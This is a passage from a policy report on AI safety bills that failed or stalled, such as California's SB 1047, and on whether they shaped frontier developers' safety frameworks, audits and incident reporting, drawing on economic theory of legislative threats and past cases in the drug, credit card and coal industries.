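# AI bills that failed or stalled, and their effect on developers' safety practices

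## What counts as an unpassed bill, and which safety practices are at issue

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States, Canada and elsewhere have proposed many laws for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The proposals would have required these companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check the work, report accidents to the government, or keep certain products away from children. Few have become law. Many of the companies adopted some of these practices anyway over the same period, and it is unclear how much the unpassed bills influenced them.

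Unpassed bills might have affected safety practices in several ways. A company may adopt a practice to make a law less likely, to prepare for one it expects, or to have something to offer when negotiating a bill's wording. A failed bill may also serve as the first draft of a later law. Sceptics reply that the companies had their own reasons and would have done much the same without any bill.

Some proposals became law in milder form. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, covers events to June 2026 and found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. The enacted laws matter here for what earlier, failed bills contributed to them. They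 also complicate the evidence, because a large developer that publishes a safety policy after California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 may simply be complying with it.

### How a bill fails

A bill that passes both chambers can still fail if the governor or president vetoes it. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Kohler and Klaus, 2024, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*). In his veto message, Newsom endorsed the bill's safety aims and promised more work with the legislature, so developers had little reason to think the matter was settled.

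Far more bills lapse because the legislature's fixed term ends before they pass, and they then have to start again from the beginning. In December 2024, a group of U.S. senators introduced *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, a bill to create that office in the Commerce Department. It went to committee and lapsed about two weeks later, without being voted down, when the 118th Congress ended.

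A single US senator can also block a bill, at least temporarily, by objecting when another senator asks for unanimous consent to skip the usual steps. On 29 September 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent on a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with senators from both parties. A bill blocked this way can still pass, but it has to go through the slower process of committee and floor debate. Two days later Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

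Sponsors sometimes withdraw their own proposals. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its draft AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue. The nearest American case is a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which, unlike the directive, would have shielded developers from regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the 2025 budget bill in early July, the trade outlet Biometric Update reported. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, publicly called a ten-year ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update, and urged Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models.

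Other bills are simply delayed, and the delay is hard to date because no event marks it. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced systems, and companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill was referred to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and Legisletter's bill tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists no later action. Sponsors of a delayed bill may still be pursuing legislation. A year later, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

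Pending bills also count as unpassed. Federal proposals will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress. They include three that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as the serious frontier AI bills on the table in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act.

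### The companies and the practices

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The American ones that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft also belongs on most lists. CSIS lists all of these except Meta among the firms that have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluate their models before release. Bills usually define frontier developers by the amount of computation used to train a model, often combined with the model's cost or the company's revenue. The child-safety bills also cover companies that offer chatbots as companions, including some, such as Character.AI, that are not frontier developers.

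Most of these bills centre on the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. For instance, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company commits to withholding it until specified safeguards are in place. SB 1047 called the document a "safety and security protocol". CSIS compared six state bills with a European code of practice, an international set of company pledges and a proposal by Anthropic, and found some version of the document in all nine. The American bills limit it to catastrophes, which they typically define as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The European code also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation.

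A system card is a narrower document that a developer publishes with a particular model to report on its tests, risks and safeguards. Legislators tend to call it a transparency report. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that one federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would require developers to publish the report no later than the model's release and to cover intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments, mitigation steps and any third-party involvement.

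Anyone can see whether a company has published these documents, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the company follows them or has tested as carefully as it says. This is the argument for outside audits. An outside audit can mean that independent experts test a model directly for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, or that an auditor checks whether the company's staff followed its safety framework. A company can accept one and refuse the other, so a claim that it "agreed to audits" is ambiguous.

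Incident reports describe what goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act text from Representative Trahan's office (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" with a list that starts with unauthorized access, modification and exfiltration (theft by copying data out). New York's law sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to CSIS, while deadlines under California's law and the European code depend on severity. Who receives the report also matters, because the public might learn nothing from the confidential reporting in the Great American AI Act draft but can read about an incident that a company describes on its own website.

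Whistleblower channels give employees a way to raise safety concerns, inside the company or with a public authority. They are of limited use without protection from retaliation, so bills on the subject usually cover both. CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the nine documents it compared, but not in New York's law or the company pledges.

Age limits belong to a separate part of the debate, about chatbots and children. They include bans on certain products for minors, checks on a user's age, and restricted versions of a product for teenagers. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors, according to Senator Blumenthal's office.

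### The main bills

The seven proposals below recur throughout this report. One of them, Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework, was only an outline with no bill text, but it is included because it put licensing on the agenda early.

| Proposal | Date and place | Central demand | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | September 2023, US Senate | A licence from an independent oversight body for developers of advanced general-purpose models | Congress never enacted it |
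| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27 | June 2022, Canada | Risk assessment and mitigation for "high-impact" AI systems | Lapsed on 6 January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended |
| SB 1047 | February 2024, California | Safety protocols and yearly outside audits for developers of the largest models | Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| Moratorium on state AI laws | May 2025, US Congress | A ten-year halt to state regulation of AI | The Senate removed it from the budget bill in July 2025 |
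| AB 1064 | 2025, California | No companion chatbots for children where certain harms are foreseeable | Governor Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025 |
| GUARD Act | October 2025, US Senate | No AI companions for minors | Cleared committee in April 2026; no floor vote on record |
| AI Safety Board bill (Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act) | September 2026, US Senate | A federal board with enforceable standards and access to models before release | Senator Cruz blocked it on 29 September 2026 |

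The GUARD Act has come furthest of the federal bills that would regulate companies. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), an announcement from the sponsor's office, reports that the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. The committee reported it to the full Senate on 11 May, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*GUARD Act*) lists it on the Senate's calendar with no later vote. Unless both chambers act within weeks, it will lapse as well.

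Warner's AI Safety Board bill is easy to confuse with the Secure AI Development Act, which he had announced that July. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), the July bill would create a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. It would give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The AI Safety Board bill has a different regulator and a longer period of access.

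Two of the failed ideas have been proposed again. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would override state laws for three years instead of ten (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Licensing returned in the MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues report would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. "Failed" in the table therefore refers only to a particular text, and later bills may well include the same demand.

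### When a bill can take credit

A bill shaped a practice only if the developer would have acted differently had nobody introduced the bill. Much of what people say about the influence of failed bills does not meet this demanding standard. Usually they argue only that the practice came after the bill.

When a developer adopts a practice that a failed bill would have required, the bill may not be the cause. Suppose a senator introduces a bill in March that would make AI developers hire an outside auditor every year and publish the results. Halden, a fictional developer, hires an auditor in June, and the bill dies in September. But in January, Halden's largest customer, a bank, had written an audit into its contract with a July deadline, so Halden would have hired the auditor in June anyway. The bank wanted only a private report, and Halden published the findings because the bill would have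 required it. In this case, the bill led Halden to publish the audit but not to commission it.

Timing can also hide a bill's effect. If Halden had been about to drop an existing audit to save money but kept it because the bill was pending, the bill would have affected its practices without any visible change. Looking only for new practices will miss such effects.

The real cases have many rival explanations. Kohler and Klaus note that supporters of SB 1047 argued it mostly wrote into law what developers had already promised at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. If they were right, the bill is unlikely to have caused the promises, though it might have made companies keep them. Companies can also influence legislatures, and CSIS describes the present consensus as a "complex coevolution" of the two.

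The same event sometimes prompts both a bill and a safety practice. Roll Call reported that Senator Andy Kim, speaking in support of Warner's bill, cited safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed in the preceding weeks and steps some of them had taken in response. The incidents could explain both those steps and much of the bill's support. Developers also face pressure from the executive branch. In early December 2026 the SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An audit contract signed that month is therefore poor evidence that any bill in Congress influenced the developer.

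The evidence will always be indirect, because we can't observe what companies would have done in 2024 without SB 1047, but some of it is much stronger than timing alone. If a practice copies an unusual detail of a bill, one with no obvious commercial purpose, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. It also helps if companies the bill would have covered changed while similar companies did not, or if a practice faded once the bill was dead. Internal documents from the time would be better still, though few are public. Public statements about motive deserve some suspicion, since a company that fought a bill would rather present the practice as its own idea, and the bill's sponsor has reason to claim credit.

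## Legislative threats: how a bill can change conduct before it passes

A bill has no legal force until it passes, but companies plan around the law they expect. If lawmakers seem likely to impose an expensive rule, a company may change its behaviour to prevent the rule or prepare for it. Legal scholars and economists have studied both responses in other industries, such as drugs, credit cards and coal, where companies' behaviour is easier to measure.

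### Threats as bargains

In *Legislative Threats* (2006), the legal scholar Guy Halfteck used ten case studies to argue that lawmakers often control companies by threatening to legislate. A legislator demands a change, signals that an unwelcome law will follow if the companies refuse, and implies a promise to drop the law if they agree. Halfteck treats this as an informal bargain in which the legislator holds off on legislating in return for a change in conduct.

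Halfteck distinguishes explicit, implicit and anticipatory threats. A senator who tells an industry to cut its prices by spring or face a cap is making an explicit threat. An implicit threat leaves the demand or the consequence unsaid, and a hearing or a newly introduced bill may convey it. In the anticipatory case, companies expect a threat and change their conduct before any legislator makes one.

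For a threat to work, companies must believe the legislator means it, which Halfteck calls the credibility condition. Legislators can earn that belief by committing in public, by having carried out earlier threats, or by being angry enough to follow through even if it hurts them. Companies must also think the law is likely enough to pass, which is the effectiveness condition. A threat can easily meet one condition and fail the other. Senator Hawley may be serious about his bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, but a developer that thinks the bill can't get through the Commerce Committee has little reason to react.

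The implied promise that compliance will spare companies from legislation is also weak. One legislator cannot stop colleagues from proposing the same law the next year, so companies that comply may get only a short reprieve.

Halfteck saw practical advantages in these bargains. Companies know more about their business than lawmakers do, and negotiation reveals some of that knowledge, so the result may be better designed than the law would have been. But Halfteck concluded that lawmakers should not use legislative threats at all, because a threat lets one legislator change policy without a majority and leaves no law for the president to veto or the courts to review.

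*Shakedown at Gucci Gulch*, a law review article, gives a more cynical explanation for lawmakers' threats, arguing that Congress often preys on special-interest groups. If so, a threat may produce campaign donations and lobbying fees without changing how companies behave.

In *Soft Law* (2008), Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner argued that congressional resolutions without legal force can still change behaviour, because people learn from them what Congress believes and what it might enact later. A failed bill can provide the same sort of information, especially if it came close to passing. A company can use that information to revise its forecast of the law without feeling threatened.

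### Forestalling a law

Forestalling means adopting a practice in order to make a law less likely or weaker. Whether it pays depends on how far the practice changes the odds. Let L be the cost of the law to the company, p₀ the probability that it passes if the company does nothing, and p₁ the probability if the company acts. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p₀ × L. Acting has an expected cost of p₁ × L plus C, the cost of the practice itself. Acting is therefore cheaper when

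C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Suppose a law would cost Halden, the fictional developer from the previous section, $100 million. A voluntary practice that cut the law's chances of passing from 0.4 to 0.1 would be worth up to 0.3 × $100 million, or $30 million, to Halden. If lawmakers respond by weakening the bill instead of dropping it, Halden saves money because the law would cost it less.

A high probability that the law will pass does not by itself give Halden a reason to adopt the practice. If the law has a 0.9 chance of passing whatever Halden does, p₀ and p₁ are equal and Halden gains nothing from the practice.

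Most laws cover a whole industry, which creates a free-rider problem because each company would like the others to pay for preventing the law. Suppose five developers face the same law and each can account for a fifth of the reduction in its probability. Halden alone can then lower the probability by only 0.06, which is worth $6 million. If the practice costs $10 million, the results for Halden are as follows.

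| Who adopts the practice | Cost to Halden ($m) | Expected saving to Halden ($m) | Net gain to Halden ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halden alone | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| All five developers | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| The other four | 0 | 24 | 24 |

All five companies do better if they all act, but none will go first, which is a good reason to make a joint promise. Each would still be tempted to cheat. Halden, for example, does best when the other four keep their word and it quietly breaks its own. The companies therefore need a way to check who keeps the promise, unless it requires so little that nobody gains by cheating.

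Real companies differ more than these five do. If Halden sold mainly the product that the bill targets, the law might cost it $200 million, and acting alone would be worth $12 million, enough to cover the cost of acting. A famous company may also have more than a fifth of the influence, because lawmakers watch it more closely.

### Preparing for a law

Anticipatory compliance requires no influence over the legislature. A company adopts a practice early because it expects a law to require it and a rushed change would cost more later. If E is the cost of acting early, p the probability that the law passes and R the cost of a rushed change afterwards, acting early pays when

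E < p × R

If early preparation would save a company $50 million once a bill passes, and the bill has a 40% chance of passing, preparing early is worth up to $20 million. When a law is almost certain to pass, a company has the strongest reason to prepare for it and no reason to try to head it off.

R is small if the law gives companies plenty of time to comply. Companies can also prepare in stages, leaving the expensive and irreversible steps until they know more. Owners of American coal-fired power plants did something similar when a legal challenge made it uncertain which plants a pollution rule would cover. They were less likely to install scrubbers, the costly equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, at plants with a lower chance of being covered. At those plants, they tended to buy emissions permits or switch to lower-sulphur coal, which they could stop doing at any time.

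The motives should produce different behaviour. A company trying to forestall a law wants lawmakers to notice, so it will announce the practice, preferably before an important vote, and do no more than it needs to. A company preparing for the law doesn't need publicity, and it will follow the bill's wording more closely and start with whatever takes longest to build. Many companies will have both motives, since a practice that impresses lawmakers may also save money if the law passes anyway.

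### After the bill dies

When a bill dies, a company that adopted a safety practice to forestall it has to judge whether the threat of legislation has gone too. If it has, the company gains nothing by continuing, so the practice should fade. But the practice may be worth keeping if dropping it would provoke lawmakers into trying again. With L at $100 million, Halden would keep paying $10 million as long as stopping would raise the chance of a new law by more than 0.1.

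After a bill fails, a company that was preparing for it will consider how likely a similar law is. If that probability falls from 0.4 to 0.05, the value of early preparation falls from $20 million to $2.5 million, and the company should stop most of it. If a governor vetoes a bill but promises to work on another, the probability may barely change, in which case the company should continue preparing.

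Sunk costs can lead a developer to keep a practice even if nobody expects another bill. Suppose Halden spent $20 million on a testing laboratory because of the bill. The laboratory costs $2 million a year to run and is worth $3 million a year to Halden's engineers and customers. Over ten years, the total cost of $40 million exceeds the benefit of $30 million, so Halden would not have built it without the bill. But once the laboratory exists, closing it would save $2 million a year and lose $3 million a year in benefits, so Halden keeps it.

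Halden would cancel an outside audit that costs $5 million every year and is worth $3 million, because it has no such protection. So if a practice survives after the bill fails, that is weak evidence that the bill had nothing to do with it. Practices with high yearly costs are more informative, because a company has to decide each year whether to keep paying.

Public promises fall in between. Leaving one in place may take little effort, and withdrawing it attracts attention, so a company may keep the promise on its website while doing less to fulfill it.

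### Drug prices during the Clinton health reform

Some of the best evidence of forestalling comes from President Bill Clinton's failed attempt to overhaul health care. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) studied American drug companies during that attempt. In the spring of 1993, leaks suggested that Clinton's task force would impose price controls on drugs. The plan he presented that September left out price controls and relied on the bargaining power of large buyers. The effort collapsed a year later.

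Merck had already tried acting alone in 1990, when it pledged to keep its price rises at or below inflation. No other major drug company joined it. Others followed only when the political danger grew. By March 1993 nine companies, including Merck, had made the pledge, and another twelve did so during the year. Their trade association asked the Justice Department for an exemption from antitrust law so that it could enforce a common policy, with independent audits and a procedure for companies that broke it. The department refused on 1 October 1993.

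By then the companies seem to have coordinated anyway. Chance is very unlikely to explain their price changes. Ellison and Wolfram collected monthly list prices for 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs from 1989 to 1996. In the six months to October 1993, 82 of the 162 price changes they recorded fell between 4.15% and 4.25%. Before that, no six-month period had more than one or two changes of 4.2%. The number was a strange choice because consumer price inflation had not been above 4% since July 1991, but it matched the 1992 rise in producer prices for drugs, which the head of the trade association had quoted in a speech in March.

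To test whether politics was behind it, Ellison and Wolfram compared companies by their exposure to regulation. Companies that relied on drugs for the elderly were more exposed because the government could easily influence prices through Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. These companies were more likely to settle on a price increase of 4.2%, though the result was only significant at the 10% level. In 1992 they had been more likely than others to raise prices by more than that.

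Companies with many years left on their patents also had a lot to lose, but they were no more likely to make pledges. Their political donations grew faster instead, which fits the cynical account of threats rather well. Ellison and Wolfram suggest that companies may have used donations and pledges as substitutes for each other.

The restraint was also more visible in list prices than in what buyers paid. Hospitals, pharmacies and other buyers negotiate discounts from the list price. Ellison and Wolfram also had data on the discounted prices of antibiotics, which bunched together much less. The companies may have cared mostly about appearances, or they may have tried to hold down discounted prices and found it too hard to coordinate across so many products and customers.

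After the reform collapsed, the most affected companies showed little sign of raising prices faster to recover what they had given up, so the threat may have had a lasting effect on prices.

### The credit card cap

Credit card issuers suddenly faced a serious threat of a cap on their interest rates in November 1991. On 11 November, President George H. W. Bush remarked at a dinner that he would like credit card rates to fall. One business day later, the Senate voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14%, when the largest issuers were charging 19.8%. The banks lobbied hard, the White House backed away from Bush's remark, and by 19 November the House was unlikely to agree. But many members of Congress wanted to return to the issue in a year or so and decide based on what had happened to rates. Over the following months, newspapers and banking newsletters mostly described the threat as fading, and by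 late April 1992 it seems to have been over.

Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, used share prices to measure how investors reacted to these events. Shares in a group of the largest issuers fell more than 10% over the eleven trading days starting just after Bush's remark, while the overall market fell about 4%.

Stango also found that, in normal times, an issuer's announcement of a rate cut had no clear effect on its own shares or its rivals'. During the threat, the issuer's shares rose by more than 10% on average, and its rivals' shares rose by between 4% and 6%. A competitor's price cut is usually bad news, so the rivals' gains are hard to explain unless investors thought the cut had made regulation less likely. The rivals benefited without cutting their own rates, but the issuers that did cut gained more, so going first was apparently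 worthwhile in this case. These results rest on only three announcements, because the other two during the threat came too soon after Bush's remark for Stango to separate their effects from it.

The effect on interest rates is harder to judge. The national average fell by more than half a percentage point within a year and by more than two points within three years. The twenty largest issuers, which Congress was watching most closely, may have cut their rates by over a point more than smaller issuers did. But AT&T and other new entrants were competing mainly with the large issuers at the time. Banks were also getting better at estimating which customers would repay, which let them offer some people lower rates.

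Rates stayed low long after Congress had stopped considering a cap. Stango suspects that the threat never entirely disappeared. When a rumour later spread that President Clinton was reconsidering a cap, shares in specialist credit card companies fell by an average of 11% in a day, then recovered when the White House denied it. The fall shows that investors still took the possibility seriously, but new competition could explain the low rates equally well.

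### Pollution, disclosure and coal

Studies of pollution give the theory less support. Antweiler (2003), in *How effective is green regulatory threat?*, estimated companies' exposure to future environmental rules from their size, how heavily they polluted, how toxic their emissions were and how many people nearby were at risk. The study found that the threat of regulation did little to reduce emissions, although Antweiler acknowledged that the method might not have isolated the threat correctly. Early reports to Canada's public pollution register fit this finding. Most of the reductions came from direct regulation of a fairly small number of polluters, and companies responded much less to the threat of regulation.

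Threats may work better on disclosure, which is usually cheaper than cutting emissions. *Responding to Public and Private Politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009) examined why some large companies gave details of their emissions and climate plans to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a London non-profit that publishes such information. It found that companies were more likely to take part when states threatened to regulate their industry or when shareholders filed environmental resolutions against them. Both kinds of pressure also affected companies that were not direct targets.

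Dow Chemical and Exxon Mobil received shareholder resolutions between 2004 and 2006 and shared their emissions data in 2006 or 2007, according to the magazine SSIR. Any company that faced both shareholder resolutions and the threat of legislation may have had more than one reason to disclose, and a company that discloses its emissions has not necessarily reduced them.

Expecting a law can even worsen the problem it is meant to solve. In 2009, the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit and price carbon emissions, but the effort failed in the Senate the following year. The limits would have reduced emissions after 2013. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2013) explains that an expected carbon price should make coal cheaper now, because owners have a reason to sell their coal before the policy makes it less valuable. Cheaper coal encourages power companies to burn more of it.

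When the Senate effort broke down, coal futures rose, apparently because owners began storing more coal for later. In the version published in 2017, Lemoine estimated that the legislative process might have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010. That is a tiny fraction of American emissions, but the bill's sponsors wanted to reduce them. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* found strong evidence that coal prices also fell after the government announced the Acid Rain Program, a limit on sulphur pollution that did become law.

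### How far this applies to AI developers

Frontier developers should find it easier than drug companies to overcome the free-rider problem. In 1993 it took more than twenty companies to account for three-quarters of American drug sales, while a handful of developers train most of the leading American AI models. Each developer therefore has a larger share of the influence and can more easily watch the others. They might still face the same antitrust problem as the drug companies if they tried to enforce a joint promise.

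It is harder to tell why an AI developer adopts a safety practice than why a drug company holds its prices down. The drug company gives up revenue and gets little obvious benefit except political goodwill. A developer that tests its models may also want to avoid accidents, reassure business customers or recruit researchers who care about safety. So when a developer adopts a practice while a bill is pending, the timing is much weaker evidence that the bill was the cause.

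The gap between list prices and discounted prices closely resembles one in AI, where developers publish their safety frameworks but compliance is hard to check. If developers respond as the drug companies did, they will change their published documents more than the testing behind them.

Stango's method does not work well for AI bills. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares while California's SB 1047 was pending, and investors in Google and Meta were mostly valuing other businesses. No AI bill has produced a shock as sudden as the Senate's vote on credit cards. Many federal AI bills never reach a vote, so the theory predicts little response to them. Bills that went further, such as the two that Governor Newsom vetoed, are a fairer test.

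AI developers also face several legislatures at once, which makes bargaining harder. A promise that satisfies a California senator does not bind Congress, New York or the European Union, so a developer gains less by forestalling any one bill. Preparation becomes more attractive, because a single practice may satisfy several possible laws. If three legislatures each have an independent 0.2 chance of requiring the same practice, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. If one of the bills fails, the chance is still 0.36. A developer could therefore lose interest in bargaining with that bill's sponsor and still have good reason to keep preparing. Federal preemption would change this calculation more than the defeat of any single state bill, because it could remove the risk from every state at once.

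The coal example suggests a similar risk for AI. If a bill would restrict new models but exempt those already on the market, a developer has a reason to release its next model early, perhaps with less testing. That effect would be hard to detect because developers already have strong commercial reasons to hurry.

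## Anticipatory compliance: what developers did while SB 1047 was pending

SB 1047 is a good test of anticipatory compliance because it passed both houses of California's legislature and developers knew about it for nearly eight months before Governor Newsom vetoed it. If companies prepare for laws they expect, some should have started doing what the bill would have required during that time.

### What the bill required

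The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million. A company that adapted a covered model through further training would have had the same duties as the original developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. A state agency would have reset the computing thresholds from 2027.

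The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

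Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. SB 1047 required the protocol to describe the tests for critical harms, the conditions for a shutdown and the procedure for changing the protocol. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request. Before releasing the model, it would have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

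A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and shutting down every copy or derivative that the developer controlled. The duty therefore did not cover copies that others had downloaded and were running themselves.

From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly compliance statement. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report to the Attorney General any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model or a critical failure of its controls.

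The whistleblower section barred developers from using employment terms to stop staff from taking certain concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It protected employees who reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Developers also had to set up an anonymous internal channel, open it to contractors, and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

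Under SB 1047, a first violation could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for each later one. But these fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that failed to write a protocol, but caused no such harm or threat, faced a lawsuit and a possible court order. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could also compare its protocol with those of similar developers, which gave each company a reason to keep up with its rivals.

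### From introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, and the Senate approved it the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom received the bill on 9 September and vetoed it on 29 September. A two-thirds vote in both houses could have overridden the veto, but that would have been unusual, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

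LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between 5 June and 22 August. The amendments removed the bill's criminal penalties and softened its standard of care, according to *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in a computing magazine. A company that started preparing to comply in June would have been working from a somewhat different bill.

Developers also had time to prepare, because the bill was not an urgency measure. It would have taken effect in January 2025 at the earliest, with the first audits a year later. A company can write a protocol in a few months, so it had little reason to publish one while the bill was pending. Better security and the ability to shut a model down take longer to build, so a company preparing for SB 1047 should have started with those, although outsiders are least able to see that work.

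### When developers published their frameworks

Developers began publishing safety frameworks before SB 1047 was introduced. The non-profit evaluator METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's followed in December, according to Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025). The UK government's guide *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in autumn 2023, recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance and commit to specific safeguards at each one.

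| Company | First framework | Published | Stage of SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Before the bill |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Before the bill |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Pending |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By early July 2024 | Pending |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | After the veto |
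| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | After the veto |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | After the veto |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | February 2025 | After the veto |

Only two of the eight companies published a first framework while the bill was pending. Google DeepMind published its framework in the month the Senate passed the bill, but a summit in Seoul that month had also put safety frameworks on the agenda.

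Magic, a startup that builds coding models, is a more interesting case because it was not one of the companies that made promises at Seoul. It committed to having tests for dangerous capabilities and planned safeguards in place before releasing a model that surpassed the best existing coding models. Clark (2024, *Import AI 378*) compared the policy to Anthropic's and OpenAI's and noted that METR had advised on it. METR's advice is enough to explain the policy without SB 1047, though the bill may have made that advice more persuasive. It is also unclear whether Magic would ever have trained a model expensive enough for the bill to cover.

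None of the other companies published a first framework in September 2024, when the bill needed only Newsom's signature and the pressure to prepare should have been greatest. Four of them published their first frameworks in the same month, more than four months after the veto.

### The Seoul commitments

The obvious explanation for that cluster is a deadline. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit in France, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

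The companies agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or release the model. No government could fine a company for breaking these promises, but the deadline was public and it was easy to check whether a company had met it.

The four companies all finished preparing within days of the Paris summit, when California had no comparable deadline. They might have kept preparing after the veto because they expected California to try again, but that would not explain the timing.

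Companies less exposed to California law also published frameworks, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. The bill may still have influenced American companies. Based on the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, seven of the nine original American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the seven from other countries. Excluding Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published theirs before the bill existed, five of the seven remaining American signatories did so. The difference is small given so few companies, and the American ones also tended to be richer and closer to the frontier.

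The bill could have influenced the Seoul commitments. California's Senate passed SB 1047 on the day the two governments announced them, and the American signatories certainly knew about the bill. But the signatories came from six countries, and a California bill is unlikely to have been the main reason that Zhipu in China or Mistral in France signed.

European law is another rival explanation. Pistillo points out that by January 2025, a draft code of practice under the EU's AI Act called for developers to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework". The name is very close to SB 1047's "safety and security protocol", but the AI Act, unlike SB 1047, had already become law. A company that sold its models in Europe could have been preparing for the AI Act whether or not SB 1047 influenced it.

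The Seoul deadline seems to have done more to get companies to publish something than to keep the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, did not fully keep it.

### Comparing the wording

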